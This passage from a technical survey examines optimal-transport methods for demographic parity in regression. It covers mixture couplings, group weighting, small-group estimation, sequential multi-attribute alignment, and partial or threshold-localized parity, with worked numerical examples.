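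To avoid this, Delon and Desolneux allow only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. For two groups, their method works as follows:

1. Describe each group as a mixture of normal components.
2. Compute the squared W2 distance between every component of one group and every component of the other, using a formula that needs only means and covariances.
3. Find the cheapest way to match the components' shares.
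4. Move each component onto its partners by shifting and stretching it.

With ten components in each group, the table of component pairs has 100 entries, regardless of the number of people or features. *A Relaxed Wasserstein Distance Formulation for Mixtures of Radially Contoured Distributions* (2025) extends the approach to components of other shapes.

The restriction can increase the transport distance. In the bell curve example, the squared distance rises from 0.40 to 2 because the method sends some people on each side of 0 to the far point. Delon and Desolneux prove an upper bound on the increase that depends only on the spread of the components, so the increase is small for tight clusters.

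Mixture transport would not remove the middle score in the two-cluster example. A's lower component contains 50% of the group, and B's only 20%. The optimal matching therefore still pairs the remaining 30% of group A with B's upper component, and the barycenter again has clusters at 20, 50 and 80. Mixture transport does change how A's lower cluster is split. It gives every member the same 40% share at 20 and 60% share at 50, whatever their rank. If the developer keeps parity by drawing lots, everyone in the cluster faces the same lottery, instead of a sharp cutoff between nearly identical people.

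*Regularity as Regularization* (Paty, d'Aspremont and Cuturi, 2019) limits the slope of the map directly. It looks for the map that brings a group closest to the target without exceeding a chosen slope. In one dimension, this means fitting an increasing curve with limited slope to the ordinary transport map, which takes about as long as sorting.

With a maximum slope of 10, the members of A's lower cluster would end up between about 33 and 43, and those of B's upper cluster between about 64 and 74. No two members of the same cluster would be more than about 10 points apart. The smooth map would equalize the groups' averages, but a cutoff of 75 would pass half of A and nobody in B, so the KS gap would rise from 0.3 to 0.5.

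In several dimensions, the method is also slow. It alternates between solving a transport problem and solving an optimization problem with one constraint for every ordered pair of people, or nearly a million for 1,000 people. Each new person then requires another, smaller optimization. Paty and colleagues can reduce the number of constraints by dividing the starting data into clusters and requiring smoothness only within each one. This lets the map jump between clusters, but in the two-cluster example the troublesome jump is inside a cluster.

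### What the experiments can show

No published fairness experiment appears to vary how clustered the predictions are while keeping everything else the same. Charpentier and colleagues come closest with their synthetic data, although they do not present it as a test of multimodality. In group A, the expected outcome is $5X_1+3X_2+20$, where both features are uniform between 0 and 10. In group B, it is higher by $15+2(X_1-5)^2$. By this formula, about 28% of group B should have an expected outcome above 100, but the experiment clips all outcomes and predictions at 100. As a result, predictions pile up at or just below 100 in group B but not in group A.

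Aligning the groups with the barycenter would spread these members of B between about 86 and 100, largely by chance. Charpentier and colleagues report that matching the full distributions can substantially distort predictions, while parity at a few thresholds leaves more of them unchanged. But their groups also differ in average level, and they tested only one design, so we can't tell from their results how much of the distortion comes from the pile-up. Ties probably matter in this experiment too, because the base predictor was a single decision tree with at least 20 people in each leaf, so 4,000 people could receive at most 200 different predictions.

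The 2020 tests by Chzhen and colleagues are even less informative about ties, because their random forests averaged 1,000 trees and so probably produced few identical predictions. Chzhen and colleagues also reported only the squared error and the KS gap, neither of which shows whether alignment separated similar people. A direct test would measure how far apart the aligned predictions are for pairs of people in the same group with nearly equal base predictions.

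## What happens when one group is much smaller than the other?

The last of Charpentier and colleagues' four criticisms is that transport methods may behave poorly when one group is much smaller than the other. Two problems fit this description. The barycenter weights each group by its share of the population, so the small group's predictions move almost all the way to the large group's distribution. The sample also contains few members of the small group, which makes their ranks within the group hard to estimate. A developer can change the weights, but this does not remove the estimation error.

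### Who moves

Suppose group A is 95% of the population and group B is 5%. If the gap between the groups at some rank is $d$, a member of A at that rank moves $0.05d$ and a member of B moves $0.95d$. (The W1 target would move only B.) The added squared error over the population is

$$0.95\times(0.05d)^2+0.05\times(0.95d)^2=0.0475\,d^2,$$

and B bears 95% of it. In general, when there are two groups, a group with share $p$ bears a share $1-p$ of the added error.

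As the smaller group shrinks, parity can add less error overall while adding more within that group, so a developer who tracks only the overall error would wrongly conclude that parity had become less harmful. In the running example, where B is 20% of the population, parity adds 20 to the expected squared error overall and 80 within B. If B shrank to 5% with the same predictions, the overall increase would fall to 5.9, while the increase within B would rise to 113.

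The unfairness measure of Chzhen and Schreuder has the same weakness, because it weights each group's distance to the barycenter. It would also fall from 20 to 5.9, even though the two distributions would be just as far apart. Their bound on the KS gap therefore includes a factor of one over the smallest weight, and this factor is 20 here. They note that weighting the KS gaps too would remove the factor, but that would also hide the small group's KS gap. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the distance between every pair of groups, whatever their sizes.

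### Other weights

Parity does not require weights equal to the population shares. Chzhen and Schreuder compare population-share weights with equal weights and with weights inversely proportional to the shares. The results below are for the running example, where group B is 5% of the population.

| Weights on A and B | Common distribution | Added squared error in A | In B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
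| 95% and 5% (population shares) | $N(49.5, 9.75^2)$ | 0.3 | 112.8 | 5.9 |
| 50% and 50% (equal) | $N(45, 7.5^2)$ | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 5% and 95% (inverse) | $N(40.5, 5.25^2)$ | 112.8 | 0.3 | 107.2 |

Equal weights give both groups the same added error but multiply the total at each rank by about 5.3, from $0.0475d^2$ to $0.25d^2$. They also make each member of B count 19 times as much as each member of A. Chzhen and Schreuder say this choice depends on the application and its social context.

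They also suggest that equal weights keep a salary budget unchanged. Equal weights do keep the average of the two group averages at 45, but the payroll depends on the size of each group, and here average pay over all employees would fall from 49.5 to 45. If the smaller group were better paid, the payroll would rise.

The first work on repairing data with barycenters weighted the groups by their population shares, according to Montesuma, who instead repairs toward the equally weighted barycenter. The choice of weights matters little when the groups are similar in size. On the Adult data, where about a third of the people are women, equal weights require only about 14% more squared movement than population shares.

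Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2024) point out in *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* that equal weights do not produce equal burdens when there are more than two groups. Suppose three groups have distributions of the same shape with averages of 40, 50 and 90. The equally weighted barycenter has an average of 60, so the groups move by 20, 10 and 30 points. No common distribution is equally far from all three. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for approximately equal distances, although their experiments use three-dimensional shapes, colors and learned representations rather than predictions about people.

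### Moving further is not always losing

Squared error is the same for a raise and a pay cut of the same size. If the predictions are salaries, population weights raise the average member of B by 9.5 points and lower the average member of A by half a point. Inverse weights would raise the average member of B by only half a point. Population weights therefore give B the largest squared error because they raise its members' pay the most.

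Whether a group's predictions move up or down depends on which group starts ahead. If the 5% had the higher salaries, population weights would remove 95% of their advantage. Upward moves can also do harm, as with inflated credit scores. Developers should therefore report the size and direction of each group's average change, since the added squared error shows only the size.

### Equal burdens without seeing the group

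Equalizing the burdens of two groups with equal weights requires knowing each person's group. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) construct a predictor that satisfies parity and equalizes the burdens without knowing anyone's group, in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*.

This approach compares how common each combination of features is within each group. Subtracting one group's feature distribution from the other's leaves an excess of features typical of A and an equally large excess of features typical of B. The predictor matches the base predictions in the two excesses by rank and moves each matched pair to its midpoint. People whose features are equally common in both groups keep their base predictions. The final distributions are equal because the shared part of the feature distribution receives the same predictions in both groups, and so do the two excesses after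 they are moved. The average squared movement is also equal across groups, because the two excesses are the same size and equally far from their midpoint.

Chzhen and Schreuder argue against using this predictor in practice because it in effect guesses each person's group. Suppose it matches people with A-typical features and a base prediction of 60 to people with B-typical features and a base prediction of 45, and gives them all 52.5. A member of B who has the A-typical features then falls from 60 to 52.5, even if the purpose was to help B. Chzhen and Schreuder recommend letting the predictor use the group instead. The equality also concerns only the distance from the best group-blind predictions, not the errors in predicting actual outcomes.

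### Estimating the ranks of fifty people

Even with ideal weights, a developer has to estimate ranks from a sample. The table compares Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the expected KS gap with the gap expected when the larger group's sample is big enough to make its error negligible.

| People sampled from the smaller group | Bound on the expected KS gap | Approximate expected KS gap |
|---|---|---|
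| 50 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The last column uses the standard result that the largest distance between the empirical and true cumulative distribution functions averages about $0.87/\sqrt m$ for a sample of $m$ people. Here $m$ is the number of people in the rank half.

A bound of 0.84 therefore means only that the theorem cannot rule out a large gap, not that one was measured. In the running example, alignment with 50 people from B would on average reduce the KS gap from 0.54 to about 0.17, a clear improvement but still far from parity.

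The 2020 experiments provide little direct evidence about groups this small. In LAW, for example, about 15% of the students were not white, but they still numbered about 3,100. The optimality result in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* concerns algorithms that approach strict parity as the sample grows, so it also leaves open how close they come with 50 people.

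Estimation error also makes individual predictions less accurate. Suppose a sample has 950 members of A and 50 of B, in proportion to the population. For someone at the median, the standard error of the estimated rank is 2.3 percentage points in A and 10 in B. An error of that size shifts the aligned prediction by about 0.6 points in A and 2.4 in B. Errors in B's quantiles matter much less, because those quantiles have a weight of only 5% in the common distribution.

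The bound on average accuracy makes this difference hard to see. It includes the term $\sum_s p_s/\sqrt{N_s}$, where $N_s$ is the number of people sampled from group $s$. If the sample of $N$ people has the same shares as the population, then $N_s=p_sN$ and each group adds

$$\frac{p_s}{\sqrt{p_sN}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_s}{N}}.$$

In the sample of 1,000, the error per person is proportional to $1/\sqrt{950}\approx.032$ in A and $1/\sqrt{50}\approx.141$ in B, more than four times as large. Weighted by group size, A adds .031 to the average and B adds .007, so the group with the worse estimates contributes less than a fifth of the total.

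### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a larger sample of the smaller group, which doesn't need to include outcomes. But halving the error takes four times as many people, and a company with 50 employees from that group cannot find 150 more.

A developer could instead keep the sample at 1,000 and draw 500 people from each group, while still weighting the groups by their true shares. The error per person would fall from .141 to .045 in B but rise from .032 to .045 in A. The population average would rise from .038 to .045, so a developer who is judged on average error has no reason to do this.

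Another way to get more from a small sample is to use all 50 people for both the ranks and the quantiles. This lowers the expected KS gap from about 0.17 to 0.12, but the guarantee on the averaged gap no longer holds, because it depends on splitting the sample.

Pooling several small groups gives better estimates for the pooled group but no longer ensures parity for each group within it. Suppose the majority's predictions average 50, and two equally sized small ethnic groups average 40 and 60. If the small groups are merged into "other", the merged group also averages 50. Alignment gives "other" the same distribution as the majority but preserves the order within "other", so predictions for the first small group stay well below those for the second on average.

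Smoothing replaces the raw sample with a simpler curve. If B's predictions are normal, fitting a normal curve to the 25 people in the rank half lowers the standard error of a median member's rank from 10 to 8 percentage points. But if half of B has predictions near 20 and half near 80, the fitted curve places the lower cluster near rank 0.16 and the upper one near 0.84. This leaves a KS gap of about 0.34, no matter how many people the developer samples.

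*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that estimated approval rates with a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding a few imaginary people to each group. If a lender rejected all five applicants in a group, adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection raises the group's estimated approval rate from zero to one in seven. This makes the estimates more stable but also makes a real disparity look smaller.

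### Crossed attributes

Even large datasets contain small groups when groups are defined by several attributes at once. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and six age bands make 60 combinations. A sample of 10,000 people has about 167 per combination on average, and far fewer in the rarest ones. Ten yes/no attributes make 1,024 combinations.

Auditors care about these combinations because checking one attribute at a time can miss large disparities. Suppose white men and minority women have predictions near 60, white women and minority men have predictions near 40, and all four groups are the same size. Men and women then have the same distribution, and so do the two ethnic groups, but two of the combinations are about 20 points behind the other two. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) notes that parity across all combinations ensures parity for each attribute,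 but not the reverse. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) similarly notes that equalizing a classifier's true positive rates for every attribute places no limit on the gap between combinations.

When there are several sensitive attributes, a developer can treat each combination of them as a group and align all the groups. Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), who present *EquiPy*, a Python package for this kind of alignment, warn that this makes the estimates less reliable, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes while the dataset stays the same size. It also prevents the developer from enforcing parity more strictly for one attribute than for another.

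### One attribute at a time

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, propose aligning the attributes in sequence, and EquiPy implements their method. It works as follows for sex and ethnicity:

1. Estimate the distribution of predictions for men and for women, and align them with the barycenter.
2. Using the aligned predictions, estimate the distribution for each ethnic group, and align these with their barycenter.

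With sex, ethnicity and age, the method estimates 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 distributions instead of 60, so each estimate uses data from far more people. Hu and colleagues state that the result is the same as aligning all the combinations at once, and that the order of the attributes doesn't matter. Their proof relies on the fact that a one-dimensional barycenter can be computed in stages because it is an average of quantile functions.

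However, the proof and the algorithm average different distributions. The proof first aligns men and women within each ethnic group, which requires the distribution of predictions for every combination of gender and ethnicity. The algorithm uses the distributions for all men and all women. The two methods agree if the attributes are independent and each shifts predictions by a fixed amount, but can differ otherwise. In the example where the four combinations have predictions near 60 or 40, the distributions for men and women already match, as do those for the ethnic groups, so the algorithm changes nothing. Aligning the combinations directly would move everyone to about 50.

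If the attributes are correlated, the order can matter too. Suppose a population consists of 40 white men, 10 white women, 10 minority men and 40 minority women, with predictions near 60 for white people and near 40 for the rest. Aligning by ethnicity first moves everyone to about 50 and leaves nothing for the second step to correct. Aligning by sex first and then by ethnicity gives these results:

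| Final prediction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| About 45 | 60% | 20% |
| About 50 | 20% | 20% |
| About 55 | 20% | 60% |

The ethnic groups now match, but the second step has reopened a gap between men and women, with a KS gap of 0.4. Before alignment, men averaged 56 and women 44. Now men average 48 and women 52. The sequential method avoids small groups by targeting a weaker requirement than parity across combinations of attributes, and it may not meet even that requirement when the attributes are correlated.

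Hu and colleagues measured unfairness separately for each attribute and added up the results, so their experiments could not reveal a disparity between combinations of attributes. In their synthetic data, each attribute also adds a fixed amount to the outcome, so no combination has an effect beyond the sum of its attributes' separate effects.

Their main test used census data on 600,041 people in ten southern US states, with sex and race as the attributes. For log income, the method reduced total unfairness from .378 to .019 and raised the squared error by 9%, from .547 to .596. Adjusting for sex first or race first gave the same final result, probably because sex and race are nearly independent in the general population. Estimation was also easy in this test because about 96,000 people were available for the adjustment and 10.7% of the population belonged to the racial minority, so even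 minority women numbered roughly 5,000.

On a smaller dataset with 4,464 entries and ten sensitive attributes, the method left a total unfairness of 1.05, while two other methods left 1.59 and 3.77. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was .89, compared with .85 and .99 for the other two. If all ten attributes have two values, each combination has about four entries on average, too few to estimate its distribution.

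Ranks become coarse in tiny samples. A toy example in Fernandes Machado and colleagues' paper, meant only to show how to call the software, uses eight people for calibration. With four people in each group, moving past one person changes someone's rank by 25 percentage points. Aligning by origin moves one person's score from 0.79 to 0.752, and aligning by gender as well moves it to 0.361.

If a developer stops partway through the sequence of corrections, average predictions may fall for some combinations of groups. In the census data, correcting for race alone lowered the average predicted income of women outside the racial minority, who gained only once the method also corrected for sex. Hu and colleagues show that a developer can combine the correction for race with a partial correction for sex so that women's average prediction does not fall.

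### Measurements that change with the sample

A small group also makes it hard to tell whether alignment has worked. Suppose a classifier approves exactly half of each group. In a test sample with 950 members of A and 50 of B, the measured approval rates would differ by more than 7 percentage points about a third of the time. With 500 members of each group, this would happen about 3% of the time.

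Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measured this kind of instability on eight real datasets. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each dataset and calculated common measures of fairness, including the gap in positive rates. In one version they trained a new classifier on every sample. In the other they trained a single classifier and changed only the people they tested it on, so all of the variation came from who was in the test sample. The measurements varied widely, especially on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit.

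They propose to certify a classifier against the worst disparity in any population within a small Wasserstein distance of the sample. In this worst case, a person's features may change a little, but their group and outcome may not. Under the version of their condition that limits how far each person can move, a classifier passes if

$$\frac{P(\text{near the decision boundary})}{\text{smaller group's share}}+\text{measured gap}\le\text{tolerance}.$$

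Suppose 1% of people are close enough to the boundary for a small change to reverse their decision, and the measured gap is 0.02. With two equal groups, the left side of the condition is 0.01/0.5 + 0.02 = 0.04. If one group is only 5% of the population, it is 0.01/0.05 + 0.02 = 0.22, because everyone near the boundary might belong to the small group, where they would make up a fifth of the members. The condition is conservative, so a classifier that fails it may still be fair.

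Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 from HELOC and compared each sample's worst-case disparity with the disparity in the full dataset. The worst-case disparity was usually larger, as a safe certificate requires. Their theory covers yes/no classifiers that do not use the group, so it does not test or certify barycenter alignment. It also assumes that the groups' shares stay the same.

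For an aligned predictor, a change in the groups' shares is less serious than a change in one group's predictions, which breaks parity. Any weights produce a common distribution as long as the ranks are right, so when shares change, parity holds and only accuracy suffers. Suppose B is 5% of the running example and its base predictions all rise by 2 points after the developer has fitted the adjustment. The old ranks now place B's members too high, and because the adjustment stretches B's predictions to almost twice their spread, their aligned predictions rise by 3.9 points. This creates a KS gap of about 0.16. Wang and colleagues accordingly distinguish between meeting a fairness limit on the calibration data and meeting it on new data. With only a few dozen new members of B, a developer could easily mistake such a gap for chance.

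## Does aligning only part of the distribution avoid these problems?

Full parity aligns every rank in every group, including ranks that depend on two or three people and scores that affect no decision. A developer can relax this requirement by moving each score only part of the way to the barycenter, or by requiring parity only for scores that affect decisions.

### Moving everyone part of the way

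Suppose each prediction moves a share $t$ of the distance from its base value to its aligned value. At every rank, the weighted average of the groups' quantiles stays the same, so the barycenter doesn't move, and each group's distance from it shrinks to $1-t$ of its original value. The remaining squared disparity is therefore $(1-t)^2$ of the original, and the added squared error is $t^2$ of what full alignment would add. Going halfway removes 75% of the squared disparity and adds 25% of the squared error of full alignment.

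The table shows the effect in the running example, including the share of each group that passes a cutoff of 60.

| Share of the way | Squared W2 distance | Added squared error | KS gap | A above 60 | B above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0 | 0.54 | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| 1/2 | 31.3 | 5 | 0.26 | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| 3/4 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 0.13 | 10.7% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The 75% reduction is in the squared distance, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. At the halfway point, the W2 distance and the KS gap have both fallen by half, but the difference in pass rates at 60 has fallen by only 29%, from 15.9 to 11.2 percentage points.

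Still, no other predictor offers a better trade between squared error and this measure of disparity. Let $U$ be the weighted sum of squared distances from the groups to their barycenter, and let $r$ be the root-mean-square distance by which a new predictor moves the base predictions. If the new predictor leaves a disparity of $U'$, moving its predictions a further $\sqrt{U'}$ would bring both groups to a common distribution. The triangle inequality then gives

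$$r+\sqrt{U'}\ge\sqrt{U}.$$

Partial movement satisfies this with equality for every $t$. Chzhen and Schreuder proved the result in 2020 with a more general geometric argument. They also showed that minimizing the equally weighted sum of squared error and disparity leads exactly to the halfway point.

The first tenth of the adjustment removes 19% of the squared disparity and adds only 1% of the prediction error that the full adjustment would add, while the last tenth removes 1% of the squared disparity and adds 19% of that error. Halving the squared disparity adds less than 9% of it.

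When predictions are estimated, a developer has to move them somewhat further toward the barycenter to be confident of meeting a target. Chzhen and Schreuder derive a rule for this in linear models where the groups differ by a constant. If the measured root-mean-square distance from the barycenter is 4 points, the margin for estimation error is 1 point, and the target is to halve the distance, the rule moves predictions 62.5% of the way. If the margin is larger than the measured distance, the rule aligns the groups fully. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* extends partial alignment to counterfactual fairness and also adjusts the amount of movement for estimation error.

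Partial movement makes the four problems smaller but doesn't remove their causes. It has the same target as full alignment, so the choice of ground cost still matters. When one wrong prediction of 1,000 in B raises A's best scorers from about 77 to 261, moving scores halfway still raises them to 169. Moving halfway also halves the effect of an error in someone's estimated rank. A small group still bears nearly all the added error, because both groups' movements shrink by the same proportion. When predictions form clusters, partly moved scores can still reveal people's groups, as in the example with clusters at 20 and 80.

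### Parity at chosen thresholds

Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at a short list of thresholds $z_1,\dots,z_M$. In one version, the developer prescribes what share of each group must score at or below each threshold. In another, the shares only have to be equal across groups, and the algorithm finds the common shares that require the least change to the predictions.

Their method restricts predictions to a grid. For a member of group $s$ with base prediction $f$, it picks the grid value $y$ that minimizes

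$$p_s\,(y-f)^2+\sum_m \lambda_{s,m}\,\mathbf{1}\{y\le z_m\}.$$

The first term penalizes moving the prediction, weighted by the group's share of the population. The second adds a penalty $\lambda_{s,m}$ for ending up at or below threshold $m$, or a reward if $\lambda_{s,m}$ is negative. The algorithm sets these penalties using data that need not include people's outcomes. If too many members of a group score at or below a threshold, it raises that group's penalty for that threshold. When the common share isn't fixed in advance, the penalties at each threshold add up to zero across groups.

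With a single cutoff of 60 and a very fine grid, the best fees in the running example are 28.8 for group B and −28.8 for group A. A prediction of 49 in group B moves to just above 60, because the transport cost of $0.2\times11^2=24.2$ is less than the 28.8 fee for staying. A prediction of 47 stays, because moving it would cost 33.8. Predictions between 48 and 60 in group B therefore move to just above 60, while those between 60 and 66 in group A drop to 60. All other predictions stay the same, and 5.5% of each group now passes.

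This adds only 1.9 to the expected squared error, compared with 20 for full parity. But two members of B who were 2 points apart are now about 13 points apart, and the people in B who crossed the cutoff all have nearly the same score. The KS gap is still 0.54, because it occurs at a prediction of about 46, where nothing has changed.

Matching the groups at more thresholds brings their distributions closer. Between two neighboring thresholds, both cumulative distribution functions lie between the same two shares, so the KS gap cannot exceed the largest difference between neighboring shares. Matching the quartiles limits the gap to 0.25, and matching all nine deciles limits it to 0.10.

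When the shares are prescribed, each group can meet its constraints independently of the other, and the best predictor moves each person's prediction to the nearest value allowed for their rank. The group's size no longer affects the result, but the choice of targets can greatly affect the error. Suppose a developer requires both groups to have A's quartiles, which are 43.3, 50 and 56.7. Predictions in A don't change. In B, three quarters of the predictions end up just above one of these values, and the expected squared error rises by 10.5. Requiring both groups to have B's quartiles instead raises the error by about 32, which is more than the increase under full parity. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that targets far from a group's own distribution can increase the error.

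The grid itself adds some error. Their default grid has 201 values from −100 to 100, one point apart. Their general bound on the grid's contribution to squared error, $6A^2/(K-1)$ for $K$ values between $-A$ and $A$, is 300 here, which is far too loose for one-point steps. They recommend about $N^{1/3}$ grid values for a calibration sample of $N$ people, which balances this error against the bound on unfairness.

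### Parity above a threshold

Christophe Denis and Mohamed Hebiri, who co-wrote the paper with the four charges, released another localized method a week later with Sinh Le Nhat, this time using optimal transport. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* requires the groups to have the same distribution above a threshold $c$ but not below it. One of its examples is hospitals giving extra monitoring to patients with high predicted risk.

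Suppose a share $\ell$ of each group must score at or below $c$. The best prediction at rank $u$ in group $s$ is then

$$Q_s^*(u)=\begin{cases}\min\{c,\;Q_s(u)\} & \text{if } u\le \ell,\\[2pt] \max\{c,\;\sum_{s'}p_{s'}Q_{s'}(u)\} & \text{if } u>\ell.\end{cases}$$

People with ranks up to $\ell$ keep their base prediction, capped at $c$. People with higher ranks receive the barycenter's value or $c$, whichever is larger. In the running example with $c=60$ and $\ell=0.95$, members of A with base predictions between 60 and 66.4 drop to 60. The top 5% of each group receive at least 62.8. A member of B with a base prediction of 48.2 is at the boundary, so the slightest increase in that prediction adds more than 14 points to the final one.

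The formula has a flaw when the barycenter's value at rank $\ell$ is below $c$. Suppose the developer wants 20% of each group to score above 60, but the barycenter's value at rank 0.8 is only 55.6. The scores just above that rank must then be raised past 60, by as little as possible to preserve accuracy. Exactly 60 doesn't count, and 60.01 is more accurate than 60.1, 60.001 more accurate still, so there is no best predictor. The paper fixes this by adding a tiny number to the threshold, 0.00001 in its experiments. The loss of accuracy is negligible, but about 11% of each group then share the same score, just above the threshold.

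The developer can also let the algorithm choose $\ell$ to minimize squared error. With $c=60$ in the running example, the best choice leaves only 3.1% of each group above the threshold, compared with 12.7% of the whole population before alignment and 9.1% under full parity. The best tail is small because lowering some members of A to 60 adds less squared error than raising many members of B by more than 10 points. This choice adds 4.1 to the expected squared error, about a fifth of what full parity adds. But a hospital using it would unintentionally flag about three quarters fewer patients than before. If the threshold decides who gets help, the developer should set the share directly.

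### Parity over a range of ranks

*Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks instead of scores to choose which part of each group's distribution to align, and builds the alignment requirement into training. For instance, a developer might require that people between the top 10% and the top 20% of each group have the same distribution of scores. The paper argues that admissions officers and lenders face the most disputes over applicants near the cutoff, while very high and very low scorers are rarely controversial. Unlike the two methods above, this one doesn't need a person's group at prediction time.

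Training minimizes the model's loss subject to a limit $\kappa$ on the KS gap within the range. For a range that covers 10% of each group, $\kappa=0.1$ means that pass rates at any cutoff within the range may differ by at most $0.1\times0.1$, or one percentage point. Counting who passes a cutoff makes the constraint jump as scores change, so the method replaces the count with a continuous approximation. One option is a ramp that equals

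$$\max\{x+0.5,\,0\}-\max\{x-0.5,\,0\}$$

for a score $x$ points above the cutoff. Someone 0.3 points above it counts as 0.8 of a pass. Each of the two terms is convex, which makes an otherwise hard problem manageable. The algorithm replaces the second term by a straight line that touches it at the current scores, solves the resulting convex problem approximately, and repeats. He and colleagues prove that this comes close to a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a local optimum. It need not be the best model overall, and equality under the ramp isn't quite equality in actual passes.

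Aligning even a narrow range affects people outside it, because scores have to stay in order. Suppose a model in the running example gave everyone between the top 10% and the top 20% of each group the barycenter's values, which run from 55.6 to 59.5. Almost everyone in B's top tenth has a base prediction below 59.5, so their scores would have to rise to at least that value. If they rose only to 59.5 and A's top tenth kept its base predictions, a cutoff of 59 would pass 11% of each group, but a cutoff of 60 would pass 10% of A and almost nobody in B.

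He et al. also propose a weaker condition for a single cutoff, which counts only passes within the chosen range of ranks. This condition can miss large disparities. For example, a model that approves 25% of one group and 60% of another satisfies it for the range from the top 10% to the top 20%, because everyone in that range passes in both groups. The range therefore has to include the actual approval rate. He et al. recommend choosing, from the ranges that cover the historical approval rate, the one where an unconstrained model is most unfair.

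### What the experiments compared

Charpentier and colleagues ran their synthetic test 30 times, with equal groups and scores capped at 100. They compared no adjustment, parity at three thresholds, parity over a range, and full parity, which they describe as parity at every grid value. For each, they measured the root-mean-square distance from the base predictions, the violation at the chosen thresholds, and the KS gap. They also tried prescribing the quartiles of the whole population, of group A, and of group B.

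When the common shares are not fixed in advance, parity at a few thresholds is certain to distort predictions no more than full parity does, so the finding is informative only about the size of the difference. A predictor with full parity also has parity at any three thresholds, so the best predictor for those three can't be further from the base predictions.

They repeated the comparison on CRIME with boosted trees, using 60% of the communities for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The two groups had 1,032 and 962 communities. Their rule for choosing the grid would give about 7 values for a calibration set of this size, far fewer than their default of 201. The appendix shows how error rises and disparity falls as the number of thresholds grows, again on the synthetic data.

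None of these tests isolates any of the four weaknesses. The groups are equal or nearly equal in size, so the tests don't show how the methods perform on small groups. Nobody added outliers, varied how clustered the predictions were or compared ground costs. The cap at 100 also rules out heavy upper tails. The experiments show that full parity can add a lot of prediction error, which the barycenter theorem already implies. Localized parity would have performed better in them even if transport methods had none of the four weaknesses.

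*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* compares its method with the barycenter algorithm of 2020. In its simulation, the outcome is $3(x_1+x_2+x_3+S)$ plus noise. The three features are standard normal, and the group $S$ is 1 if $x_1$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The paper sets the threshold to 0 and requires half of each group's predictions to be above it. The formula implies that about 38% of the group with $S=1$ get a prediction of exactly 0. In the other group, people just either side of the median have base predictions near −2.3, but their final predictions are almost 4 points apart. Full parity would add about 15 to the expected squared error in this design, while parity only above 0 adds about 10.

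The paper also tests the method on three real datasets, using a random forest of 200 trees and 20 random splits. The datasets are CRIME, LAW (where 1,701 of 22,342 students, or 7.6%, were not white), and California Housing (20,640 census areas divided into north and south). In each case, raising the threshold lowered the squared error toward that of the base predictor and raised the KS gap. The non-white group in LAW is fairly small, but the paper doesn't vary its share or report errors for each group.

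*Enforcing Fair Predicted Scores on Intervals of Percentiles by Difference-of-Convex Constraints* (He et al., May 2026) reports high predictive performance on real datasets with parity enforced in the chosen percentile range.

### Do the four charges still apply?

Like full parity, the requirement doesn't depend on the ground cost or the scale of the predictions. When the developer prescribes the shares, the best adjustment of given predictions doesn't depend on the scale either, because the nearest allowed value is the same in points and in logs. But when the algorithm chooses the common share, the ground cost matters. With a cutoff of 60 in the running example, minimizing squared error in logs instead of points lowers the passing share from 5.5% to 4.6%. Parity above a threshold also averages the groups' quantiles in the tail, so the final scores there depend on the scale, just as the barycenter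 does.

Requiring parity only at thresholds away from the extremes protects against outliers. If an error turns B's highest prediction into 1,000, parity at a cutoff of 60 leaves everyone in A unaffected, while the barycenter raises A's top scorers by about 184 points. Parity above a threshold lacks this protection because it uses the barycenter's values at the highest ranks, where outliers do the most damage. A robust target would therefore be as useful there as in full alignment. The theory doesn't cover heavy tails in either case, because Charpentier and colleagues assume bounded outcomes and the tail method's accuracy guarantee requires the same kind of density floor as the barycenter's.

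Clusters remain a problem. In the example with two groups of equal size, the clusters are at 20 and 80, and the lower one contains half of A and a fifth of B. Parity at a cutoff of 50 adds 135 to the squared error, half as much as the barycenter. It still requires splitting a cluster on tiny differences or at random, and the people who are moved end up about 30 points from the rest of their cluster. The optimum is also not unique, because raising 30% of A to just above 50 adds as much squared error as lowering 30% of B to 50. The solution with the least error only raises members of A if the cutoff is 40, and only lowers members of B if it is 60.

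Localized parity helps somewhat with small groups. Suppose a developer has a sample of 50 people from the smaller group and sets a cutoff at its median. The share that passes will miss its target by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with an expected KS gap of about 12 points if the developer used all 50 to align the whole distribution. But a cutoff for the top 5% would depend on the two or three highest scorers. Charpentier and colleagues' bound for the tail method still shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's expected sample size, as the bound for full parity does, and the constants in their bounds depend on that group's share.

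Group sizes also still affect who moves, unless the developer prescribes the shares. If B were 5% of the running example instead of 20%, 9.5% of each group would pass under parity at 60 instead of 5.5%, because the algorithm would lower fewer members of A and raise more members of B.

### Choosing where to look

Localized parity can fail at cutoffs near the one the developer chose. After the adjustment at 60 in the running example, a lender would pass 5.5% of A and almost nobody in B with a cutoff of 61, or 31% of A and 5.5% of B with a cutoff of 55. Full parity avoids this problem because it holds at every cutoff. Localized parity is therefore better suited to decisions with a fixed, published threshold than to scores that many people use in different ways.

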